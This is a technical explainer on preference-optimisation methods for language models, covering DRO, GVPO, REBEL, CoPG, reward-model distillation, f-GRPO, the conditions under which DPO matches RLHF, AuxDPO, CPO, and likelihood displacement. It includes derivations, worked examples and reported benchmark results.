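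Comparing two responses is only one way to avoid computing $Z(x)$. Direct reward optimisation (DRO), from Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, needs just one scored response per prompt. It trains a second function $V(x)$ alongside the policy and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(R(x, y) - V(x)\big)^2\big].$$

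The best $V(x)$ is the average of $R$ for that prompt, which at the optimum equals $\beta \log Z(x)$. Single ratings are easier to collect than pairs, and Richemond and colleagues report that DRO outperforms KTO on T5 models. But with one response per prompt, distinguishing a good response from an easy prompt depends entirely on how well $V$ generalises from other prompts. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) also objects that DRO treats the whole response as one action. If a reward model scores each step of a solution, DRO uses only the sum of the scores, so, like the pair loss, it can't credit individual steps.

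When each prompt has several scored responses, the group's average can replace $V$. *GVPO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) defines this method, group variance policy optimisation, by the loss $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average of $R$ over the group. This equals the pair loss summed over all pairs in the group and divided by the group's size, so five responses supply ten comparisons.

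### Why its gradient is the policy gradient

To differentiate the pair loss, hold $\mu$ fixed. The rewards and the reference policy are constants, so $\nabla_\theta R(y) = -\beta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, and

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\big[\big(R(y) - R(y')\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y')\big)\big].$$

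Multiplying out the brackets gives four products. Two of them combine a response's $R$ with its own gradient, and they have the same average because both responses come from $\mu$. The other two combine one response's $R$ with the other's gradient. The responses are independent, so the average of each of these is a product of two averages:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -2\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\; \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]\Big).$$

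Now suppose both responses come from the current policy, so $\mu = \pi_\theta$. Then $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$ is zero, because probabilities sum to one, and the second term vanishes. The first term is the policy gradient derived earlier for the RLHF objective, here called $J$. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -2\beta\, \nabla_\theta J.$$

A descent step on the squared error is an ascent step on the RLHF objective with the learning rate multiplied by $2\beta$. In the example, with one adjustable logit per response, the initial gradient of $J$ is −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26, and the negative gradient of the squared loss is −0.70, 0.18 and 0.52.

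The identity requires $\mu$ to stay fixed during differentiation, even though it equals the policy at that moment. Otherwise the gradient would contain an extra term that lowers the error by making responses with unusual values of $R$ less likely. Ordinary training code keeps $\mu$ fixed automatically, since sampled responses enter the loss as fixed strings.

The match holds for individual samples as well as on average. For one pair, the loss multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ by $R(y) - R(y')$, so each response serves as the other's baseline. RLOO with two samples makes the same update, apart from the factor $2\beta$. Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), which Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends this pairwise update to responses that the current policy did not generate. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses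 CoPG to train on ratings from a language-model judge, on the grounds that the method accepts any reward function, needs no value network and is less sensitive to its settings than PPO.

### What changes with old samples

After the first update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio $\rho_t$, which can become so large that PPO has to clip it. The squared loss has no such ratio. Its gradient for a general $\mu$, given above, is $-2\beta$ times the covariance under $\mu$ between $R$ and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. At the RLHF optimum, $R$ is the same for every response, so this covariance is zero for any $\mu$ and the optimum is still a minimum.

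The path to that minimum does change, but training still ends at the same optimal policy. If the three responses appear equally often in the data, the first push on their logits is −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so the second response's logit initially stays the same.

The endpoint also changes when the network can't represent the optimal policy. Suppose it can only raise or lower the second and third responses together, which keeps their odds at 3 to 2. Their average reward is then 1.4, and the best available policy under the RLHF objective gives them a combined probability of 0.80. Minimizing the squared loss on fresh samples produces this policy. But if the third response is nine times as common as the second in an old dataset, their average reward in that dataset is 1.9, and minimizing the loss raises their combined probability to 0.87.

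Missing responses cause a different problem. If the data contain only the first two responses, the loss is zero whenever their log-ratios differ by 1, whatever probability the third one has. Zhang and colleagues prove that the RLHF optimum is the only minimiser if the sampling distribution gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. They note that language models meet this condition because the softmax function never outputs an exact zero, but a response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ will never appear in a dataset. The theorem also concerns the best of all possible distributions. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on a network's weights will reach that distribution, although the paper suggests that it does.

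Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, give a bound that depends on how well the data cover good responses. Take any policy $\pi^\dagger$ as a standard of comparison, and let $C$ be the largest ratio of a response's probability under $\pi^\dagger$ to its probability under $\mu$. If the average squared regression error is at most $\epsilon$ in each of $T$ rounds, the best policy among the rounds falls short of $\pi^\dagger$ in average reward by at most a constant times

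$$\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C \epsilon}.$$

If some response is 10,000 times as likely under $\pi^\dagger$ as under $\mu$, the second term is $100\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the regression has to be extremely accurate for the bound to be useful.

### REBEL: regression in rounds

REBEL, short for "regression to relative reward based RL", repeats the regression on new data. In each round, the current policy generates one response to each prompt, a second comes from the same policy or a fixed dataset, and the reward model scores both. The next policy minimises the pair loss, with the current policy in place of the reference. Gao and colleagues show that solving each round's regression exactly is mirror descent, a standard optimisation method with known convergence rates. Solving the regression approximately, with one step of a classical least-squares method, gives the natural policy gradient, which limits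 each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities.

Because the reference changes each round, the restraint on the policy weakens. An exact round multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so after $n$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{nr/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now the original starting model. This is the RLHF optimum for a penalty weight of $\beta/n$. In *GVPO++*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for GVPO, which also updates its reference. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the third response has probability 53% after one round and 99% after five. Developers who want to keep the original penalty therefore have to hold the reference fixed or subtract the penalty from the reward.

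Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia models, using GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the results at 2.8 billion parameters, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | Win rate (%) | KL from supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 28.2 | – |
| DPO on human pairs | 53.7 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 63.1 | 28.1 |
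| PPO | 67.4 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 70.2 | 29.0 |

The most useful comparison is with iterative DPO, which also trained on fresh pairs scored by a reward model but recorded only which response scored higher and used the DPO loss. REBEL's 7-point lead over it suggests that the size of the reward gap is worth keeping. REBEL's lead over PPO is smaller, and REBEL also moved slightly further from the supervised model. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL's 78.1% was nearly equal to 77.6% for PPO and 77.9% for RLOO with four samples, though the PPO and RLOO figures came from other papers. REBEL's practical advantage is that it used less time and memory than either method when measured on the 2.8-billion-parameter models.

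A second test compared REBEL and DPO by training the Llama 3 chat model with each on the same data, the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. After one round, REBEL's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, against 44.9% for DPO and 22.9% for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, another set of chat questions, REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO 34.0. A second and third round of REBEL raised the AlpacaEval result to about 50% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to about 30. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model overfit to the prompts.

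### Distilling a reward model offline

The same loss also works without sampling during training. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on preference pairs, score the responses in those pairs once, and fit the policy to the score gaps. DPO can use the pairs directly, but training a reward model first gives the policy a finite target, because the reward model's scores are finite even when every label on a pair agrees. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, and developers can regularise it separately.

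The policy still copies the reward model's mistakes, so Fisch and colleagues propose a cautious version that uses several reward models. On each batch, they train the policy towards whichever reward model its implicit rewards already fit best. A KL penalty, this time measured on the reference policy's responses, discourages the policy from making those responses unlikely.

They tested both versions on Reddit summaries with a deliberate length bias. A reward model trained on human labels provided the ground truth. It relabelled all the pairs and later scored the trained policies. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across sets, compared with 61% in the full relabelled data. On the sets where longer summaries won half the time or less, every distilled policy beat DPO and IPO, and the version with several reward models generally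 did best. On the sets that strongly favoured length, distilling a single reward model worked best.

However, the version with several reward models benefited from the experimenters already knowing which bias to guard against, since its five models were trained on data subsets with different length biases. An ensemble made from checkpoints of a single reward model brought no improvement.

Without an artificial bias in the preference data, distillation did little better than DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a Gemini model as judge, the policy distilled from one reward model beat the supervised model 65.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the policy distilled from several reward models and 64.2% for DPO. When the policy distilled from one reward model was compared directly with DPO, each won 48.2% of the time. Distillation seems to protect against skewed preference data, but it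 doesn't seem to be a general improvement on DPO.

### Group sampling, and what counts as reinforcement learning

GRPO, now a common algorithm for training models to reason, weights each response in a group by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GVPO uses the same groups but fits $R$ by regression and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

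Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and GVPO, using five responses per prompt. The starting model averaged 35.0 over five maths benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for GRPO and 52.0 for GVPO. The best of the seven other algorithms in the *GVPO++* comparison reached 49.3. These figures probably overstate GVPO's advantage, because the competing methods used settings from their original papers. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ten random seeds, GVPO led on all five benchmarks, but by only 0.6 to 2.0 points. They also report that GVPO's performance held up when they mixed in responses from earlier rounds, as the theory would suggest.

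Gao and colleagues call REBEL a reinforcement learning algorithm, while Fisch and colleagues describe almost the same loss as supervised training. For the first step on a fresh batch, regression and the policy gradient move the weights in the same direction, so the distinction is only one of naming. The methods differ once they reuse the batch, because PPO and GRPO reweight and clip old samples and the squared loss does neither. Offline distillation differs more from all of these, because the reward model never scores the trained policy's outputs.

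You also can't tell from a method's name which policy it targets. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes f-GRPO, in which the policy generates groups of responses, as in GRPO, and the loss treats those with above-average rewards as good and the rest as bad. The loss trains the implicit reward to separate good responses from bad ones, and its form depends on the chosen *f*-divergence. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it is BCO's classification loss with $\delta = 0$ and a weight on each response that depends on its reward. A hybrid version adds a loss on fixed preference pairs. Haldar and colleagues report that f-GRPO improves on GRPO in maths, and that the hybrid reduces exploitation of a learned reward model's errors in safety training.

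They also prove that, for suitable divergences and unlimited samples, the average reward rises every round until the policy produces only the highest-scoring responses. This endpoint differs from the RLHF optimum. In the three-response example, the reference policy's average reward is 0.7, so the first exact round eliminates the first response. The average is then 1.4, and the second round eliminates the second response. This leaves all the probability on the third response, whatever the value of $\beta$, whereas GVPO with a fixed reference and $\beta = 1$ would give that response a probability of 0.529.

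## When do DPO and RLHF have the same solution?

Unlike f-GRPO, DPO is supposed to end at the RLHF optimum, and the derivation given earlier proves that it does under four premises.

### What the proof assumes

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward $r^*$. This premise turns reward differences into win rates, so the policy with the right log-ratios is also the one that best predicts the labels.
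- There are enough data. Each pair needs enough labels to reveal its win rate, and the comparisons have to connect all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses. Otherwise the reward difference between unconnected responses stays unknown.
- The policy class can express every distribution over responses. As Zeng and colleagues note, the closed form for $\pi^*$ is the best of all possible policies. If a network can't represent $\pi^*$, its own best policy is a different one, and the link between reward and log-ratio breaks down. Strictly, the proof only needs the class to contain $\pi^*$.
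- Training finds the exact minimum. The proof compares the minimiser of the DPO loss with the maximiser of the RLHF objective, which may both differ from where a real run stops.

RLHF doesn't have access to the true reward either, because its reward model is trained on the same labels. If the reward model and the policy can both represent anything, and the labels determine a unique, finite reward, then DPO and two-stage RLHF end at the same policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. This follows from the result of Tang and colleagues described earlier. The first two premises therefore mainly determine whether the shared policy is optimal for the *true* reward. The two methods can reach different policies if the third premise fails, or if the reward model and the policy differ in capacity, which a later section covers.

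### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues, in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, keep every premise except the third. Let $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can produce, and let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of times labellers compared $y$ with $y'$. With Bradley-Terry labels, the implicit reward of the exact DPO minimiser is

$$\arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_\beta} \sum_{y, y'} n_{y,y'}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y') \,\|\, P_r(y \succ y')\big),$$

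where $P_r$ is the win probability under reward $r$. The proof is short. The expected DPO loss on a pair is this KL divergence plus the entropy of the true labels, and no policy can change that entropy.

If the class can express the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, every term can be zero at once and it doesn't matter how often each pair was compared. If it can't, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and DPO gives more weight to the pairs that labellers compared most often. The RLHF objective instead weights responses by how often the policy produces them.

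### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, with probabilities proportional to $(e^\theta, e^{-\theta}, 1)$. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has probability 1/3 and the mean reward is 1. The second response has the highest reward, so $\theta$ should decrease.

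For this class, the implicit reward of the first response exceeds that of the third by $\beta\theta$, while the true difference is 1. If labellers almost always compare these two responses, DPO sets $\theta = 1/\beta$, or 0.1 for $\beta = 10$, to match the true difference. But raising $\theta$ also lowers the probability of the second response, and the mean reward falls to 0.97.

RLHF moves in the opposite direction. A small change in $\theta$ shifts probability between the first two responses and barely affects the third, so RLHF responds to the difference between their rewards, which favours the second. Let $s = (1, -1, 0)$ be the derivatives of the three log-probabilities at $\theta = 0$. Near the start, the RLHF optimum is

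$$\theta \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} = \frac{1}{\beta} \cdot \frac{-1/3}{2/3} = -\frac{1}{2\beta},$$

with the covariance and variance taken under the reference policy. At $\beta = 10$ this gives −0.05. The table compares the exact solutions.

| Solution at β = 10 | θ | First response | Second response | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
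| DPO, almost all first-third pairs | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.97 |
| DPO, 50 first-third pairs, 5 of each other pair | 0.040 | 0.347 | 0.320 | 0.99 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 1.01 |
| RLHF | −0.053 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 1.02 |

DPO starts to move in the wrong direction once the pair of first and third responses is about 3.6 times as common as each of the other pairs. More labels in the same proportions don't help, because the calculation already uses the exact win rates. The data also includes every response, so missing responses don't cause the problem.

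If its reward model is accurate, RLHF can't lower the mean reward in this way, whatever the policy class. The starting policy has a KL divergence of zero, so any policy that scores better than it on the objective must also earn more reward.

Equal counts work well here because they match the pair frequencies expected when both responses are drawn independently from the uniform reference policy. With those frequencies and small reward differences, the DPO projection becomes a least-squares fit with the same solution as the formula above. The rewards in this example are large enough for the logistic curve to leave a modest gap. The original DPO recipe, in which developers sample both responses from the reference policy, therefore offers some protection that a ready-made dataset with its own mixture of pairs may not.

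It is less clear how far the example applies to language models. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it almost certainly can't represent the true reward exactly. But it usually has far more weights than there are responses in the dataset, so it can probably fit every labelled pair. The conflict would then appear in how the model generalises to other responses, which the example doesn't cover. The general analysis also assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to where it started, but developers often use $\beta = 0.1$.

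### AuxDPO

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, gives the loss extra variables to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Near the start, RLHF ignores some changes to the reward altogether. Adding an offset $\eta(y)$ to each response's reward leaves the solution unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\eta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = 0,$$

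with the gradient taken at the starting weights, because the policy gradient there stays the same. AuxDPO adds such offsets to the implicit rewards and trains them together with the policy:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(y_l) + \eta(y_w) - \eta(y_l)\big) + \lambda\, \big\|\text{average of } \eta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big\|^2.$$

The first term applies to each pair. The second, over all responses in the data, penalises offsets that break the condition.

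In the example, the condition requires the first two responses to have the same offset. Their comparison alone determines $\theta$. The implicit difference is $2\beta\theta$ and the true difference is −1, so $\theta = -1/(2\beta)$. An offset of 1.5 relative to the third response makes the other two comparisons fit too, since $-0.5 + 1.5 = 1$ and $0.5 + 1.5 = 2$. All three pairs now fit exactly, so their counts no longer affect the solution.

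The paper's toy experiment confirms this. With counts of 50, 5 and 5, DPO ended at $\theta = 0.40$ with a mean reward of 0.895, while AuxDPO ended at $\theta = -0.50$ with a mean reward of 1.199. With equal counts, DPO ended at $\theta = -0.43$ and AuxDPO again ended at $-0.50$. The DPO values correspond to $\beta = 1$, where the exact RLHF optimum is $\theta \approx -1.0$, with a mean reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moved in the right direction but only half as far as this optimum, because it solves the approximation near the starting point.

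AuxDPO is harder to justify for a real language model. If the model has many more weights than the dataset has responses, the gradients of those responses are probably linearly independent. Then only zero offsets meet the condition, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Gopalan and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term that rewards non-zero offsets, and for large models they enforce the condition only approximately, batch by batch. Their theorem doesn't cover AuxDPO with these changes.

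They tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses. They trained the models on either 80% of the benchmark or UltraFeedback, and mainly measured how often a model gave the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve comparisons, though IPO beat AuxDPO in at least one.

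A second test scored the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated on MMLU-Pro. The starting model got 25.4% right. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro questions, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%, a smaller gap.

These are large gains, but the experiments didn't include an RLHF model, so they don't show whether AuxDPO came closer to the RLHF solution. An experiment with fewer trainable weights tests the explanation more directly. AuxDPO had a marked advantage over DPO when only the last block of the network or a small adapter could change, as one would expect if it compensates for limited capacity. AuxDPO also used more memory. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it reserved about 81 gibibytes on most of the GPUs, compared with about 26 for DPO.

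### Must the optimal policy prefer the chosen response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs another premise. They state that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Let $g_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ be a policy's log-probability gap. By the closed form, the optimal policy has

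$$g_{\pi^*} = g_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Their condition is that this is positive for every pair in the data. It fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward to offset.

Take a pair with a reference gap of −3, a reward difference of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$. The RLHF optimum has a gap of $-3 + 2 = -1$, so it still favours the rejected response, and the condition fails. With Bradley-Terry labels, the chosen response wins 73% of the comparisons and loses the other 27%. The expected DPO loss as a function of the gap $g$ is therefore

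$$-0.73 \log \sigma\big(0.5(g + 3)\big) - 0.27 \log \sigma\big(-0.5(g + 3)\big).$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(0.5(g+3)) = 0.73$, which means $0.5(g+3) = 1$ and so $g = -1$. DPO and RLHF have the same solution here even though the condition fails. If these are the only two responses, both methods raise the probability of the preferred one from 5% to 27% and stop there.

The "only if" half of the theorem fails because its proof counts only the labels in which $y_w$ wins. To show that $\pi^*$ doesn't minimise the DPO loss, Yang and colleagues widen the gap slightly and find that this one-sided loss falls. In the example, widening the gap from −1 to 0 lowers it from 0.31 to 0.20, but when the other 27% of the labels are included, the loss rises from 0.58 to 0.60. The proof also never uses the violated condition. The drop in loss depends on the reward difference and $\beta$ but not on the reference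 gap, so the same argument would rule out the equivalence even for a reference policy that satisfies the condition, contradicting the other half of the theorem.

One-sided labels do change the outcome, because the DPO loss then has no finite minimiser. An appendix to the paper attributes the mismatch to this, though it acknowledges that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whatever the sign of $g_{\pi^*}$. But this is the problem of unanimous labels that Azar and colleagues identified, and it arises equally when the reference policy already favours the chosen response. A reward model trained on such labels has the same problem, so the two methods have different solutions only if RLHF uses the true reward, or a reward model kept finite by some other means, while DPO is trained on the one-sided labels.

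The analysis establishes that neither method guarantees a policy that favours the preferred response over the rejected one. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable" set of policies, which favour the rejected response but less strongly than the reference does. In the example, these are the policies with gaps between −3 and 0, and the RLHF optimum is one of them. They acknowledge that RLHF also produces such policies and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and KL penalty.

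It also argues that DPO can get stuck in this set because its gradient weakens as the gap approaches zero. In the example, the pair's gradient weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.18 by the time the gap reaches zero, so training can still make progress. But with a reference gap of −50 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight at zero is below 0.01, and training may well stop before the gap closes.

Such large gaps are common. Yang and colleagues report that, for the Llama 3 8B chat model on a set of UltraFeedback pairs, the reference gap had a standard deviation of 47 and 45.5% of pairs violated their condition at $\beta = 0.1$. That percentage is probably too high. The average reward correction, $\Delta r^*/\beta$, was only 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response would then be preferred just 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were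 probably not on the scale the theorem requires. A violation may also mean only that the preferred answer is longer, so it isn't necessarily a fault.

### Constrained preference optimisation

To enforce the preferred order, Yang and colleagues add $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[g_\pi]$ to the RLHF objective, which rewards the policy for favouring the chosen responses in the dataset. They call the resulting method constrained preference optimisation (CPO), an abbreviation it shares with contrastive preference optimisation, an earlier method developed for machine translation. The loss is DPO's with a margin $m$ for each pair:

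$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}) - m\big), \qquad m = \gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big).$$

With full Bradley-Terry labels, CPO's minimiser has a gap of $g_{\text{ref}} + (\Delta r^* + m)/\beta$. In the example, any margin $m$ above 0.5 makes the gap positive, so the policy favours the chosen response. But this policy is not the RLHF optimum, which has a gap of −1. CPO produces the preferred order by changing the objective, so it doesn't restore the equivalence between DPO and RLHF.

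The formula for $m$ can't work as written for responses of ordinary length. For a response with a log-probability of −50, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so with $\gamma = 0.25$, the value used in the experiments, the margin would be far larger than everything else in the loss. The experiments presumably used some form of normalised probability.

In the main comparison, all methods trained the Llama 3 8B chat model on the same pairs. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 26.6% for CPO, 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6, SimPO 30.0 and DPO 28.9. The 90% confidence intervals there overlap for CPO and SimPO, but not for CPO and DPO. The starting model scored 13.5% on AlpacaEval 2, about half of what Meng and colleagues measured for it. The evaluation set-up must have differed, so the scores aren't comparable across the two papers.

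CPO's lead was much larger when the reference policy was deliberately bad. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the chat model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it on the remaining pairs with the correct labels. A newer judge model scored these runs.

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | DPO (%) | CPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
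| 40% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

This is good evidence that a margin helps when the starting model is poor. It doesn't show that DPO departed from RLHF, because an RLHF policy with the same $\beta$ would also stay close to the spoiled reference. A smaller $\beta$ would let either method move further from that reference, so DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would have been an informative comparison.

The paper also derives a stricter version, E-CPOC, which requires $g_\pi \geq \gamma$ for every pair and has stronger guarantees. When the reference gap is far below $\gamma$, its loss is approximately $-\log \sigma(\beta(g_\theta - \gamma))$, which doesn't depend on the reference policy. This is a likelihood-ranking loss with a target margin, much like SimPO without length normalisation. Yang and colleagues leave experiments with E-CPOC to future work, but one of their baselines replaces negative reference gaps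 with zero before applying the DPO loss, which is equivalent to E-CPOC in the limit of $\gamma = 0$ and no smoothing. That baseline reached 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge.

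## Why can training make the preferred answer less likely?

DPO, IPO and several of the other losses discussed so far depend on the policy only through the gap between two responses' scores. That gap can widen while both responses become less likely.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.05. Training starts from the reference policy, so the initial margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. If the two probabilities end at 0.02 and 0.0005, the log-ratios are $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ and $\log 0.01 = -4.61$, the margin is 3.00, and the loss is about 0.049. The policy now fits the label closely, but it is five times less likely to write the preferred answer. The pair has lost about 0.13 of probability, which has gone to responses outside the pair. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had doubled to 0.20 and the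 rejected one had fallen to 0.005.

A response's log-probability can also fall further than it can rise. At probability 0.10, it can gain at most $\log 10 = 2.3$ but can lose any amount. When the labels always favor the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, and most of that gap must eventually come from lowering the rejected response's log-probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms experimentally that when both responses lose probability, it goes to responses outside the training distribution, so the problem is partly one of coverage.

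None of this explains why the chosen response falls, since DPO's gradient pushes it up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The explanation is that both pushes act on the same weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small descent step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, so up to a common positive factor,

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{change in the gap} \approx \|g_w - g_l\|^2.$$

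A small gradient step on a single pair never shrinks the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, but it can make the chosen response less likely. This happens whenever $g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$, that is, when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's is longer. The chosen response could not lose probability this way if every response had its own free logit, so the drop depends on how the network represents the two responses.

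### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Other researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations in a much simpler case, where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a brief supervised stage on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten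 prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space | forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
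| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The chosen token lost probability in every run. When the two tokens were opposites, the lost probability went to other spellings of the chosen one. When they were near-synonyms, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The results were similar with IPO and with models trained without the supervised stage, so none of the causes proposed earlier is necessary for the effect.

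The last layer of a language model suggests why. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$. The token's logit is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. Training on one pair moves $h$ along $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in that direction. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, agreement and plainness, with No at $(-2, 1)$, Never at $(-3, -1)$ and Yes at $(2, 1)$. The difference between No and Never is $(1, 2)$. Moving $h$ by a tenth of that raises the logit of Yes by 0.4, lowers that of Never by 0.5 and leaves that of No unchanged. The disagreement that No and Never share has cancelled out, and Yes gains on No with every step. (In the full analysis the tokens' vectors change too, which by itself helps the chosen token.)

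For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues condense their result into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses,

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the condition on gradients above, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. It can be computed in one pass over the data, without any training. When models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, middling and high scores, ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more likely. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final embeddings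 predicted the outcome. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, because nearly all the inner products between embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them.

### How training on refusals removed refusals

In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO on two chat models with the only aim of making them refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers from each model to every request and labelled refusals as better than compliance. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the winner. They then trained each model on its own pairs.

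The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The starting models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. DPO was widening the difference in probability between two refusals, much as in the single-token experiment. Probability shifted from refusals to answers that complied.

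To fix this, they divided the scores by response length, to avoid favouring long or short answers, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals dropped again when they kept more. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from a variety of models also avoided the problem.

Discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback, though it may be due more to this dataset than to the method. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have the highest scores, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. A developer who already has refusal labels could try dropping those pairs without computing any embeddings. Razin and colleagues leave open whether the filter helps with general instruction-following, where similar pairs are harder to spot.

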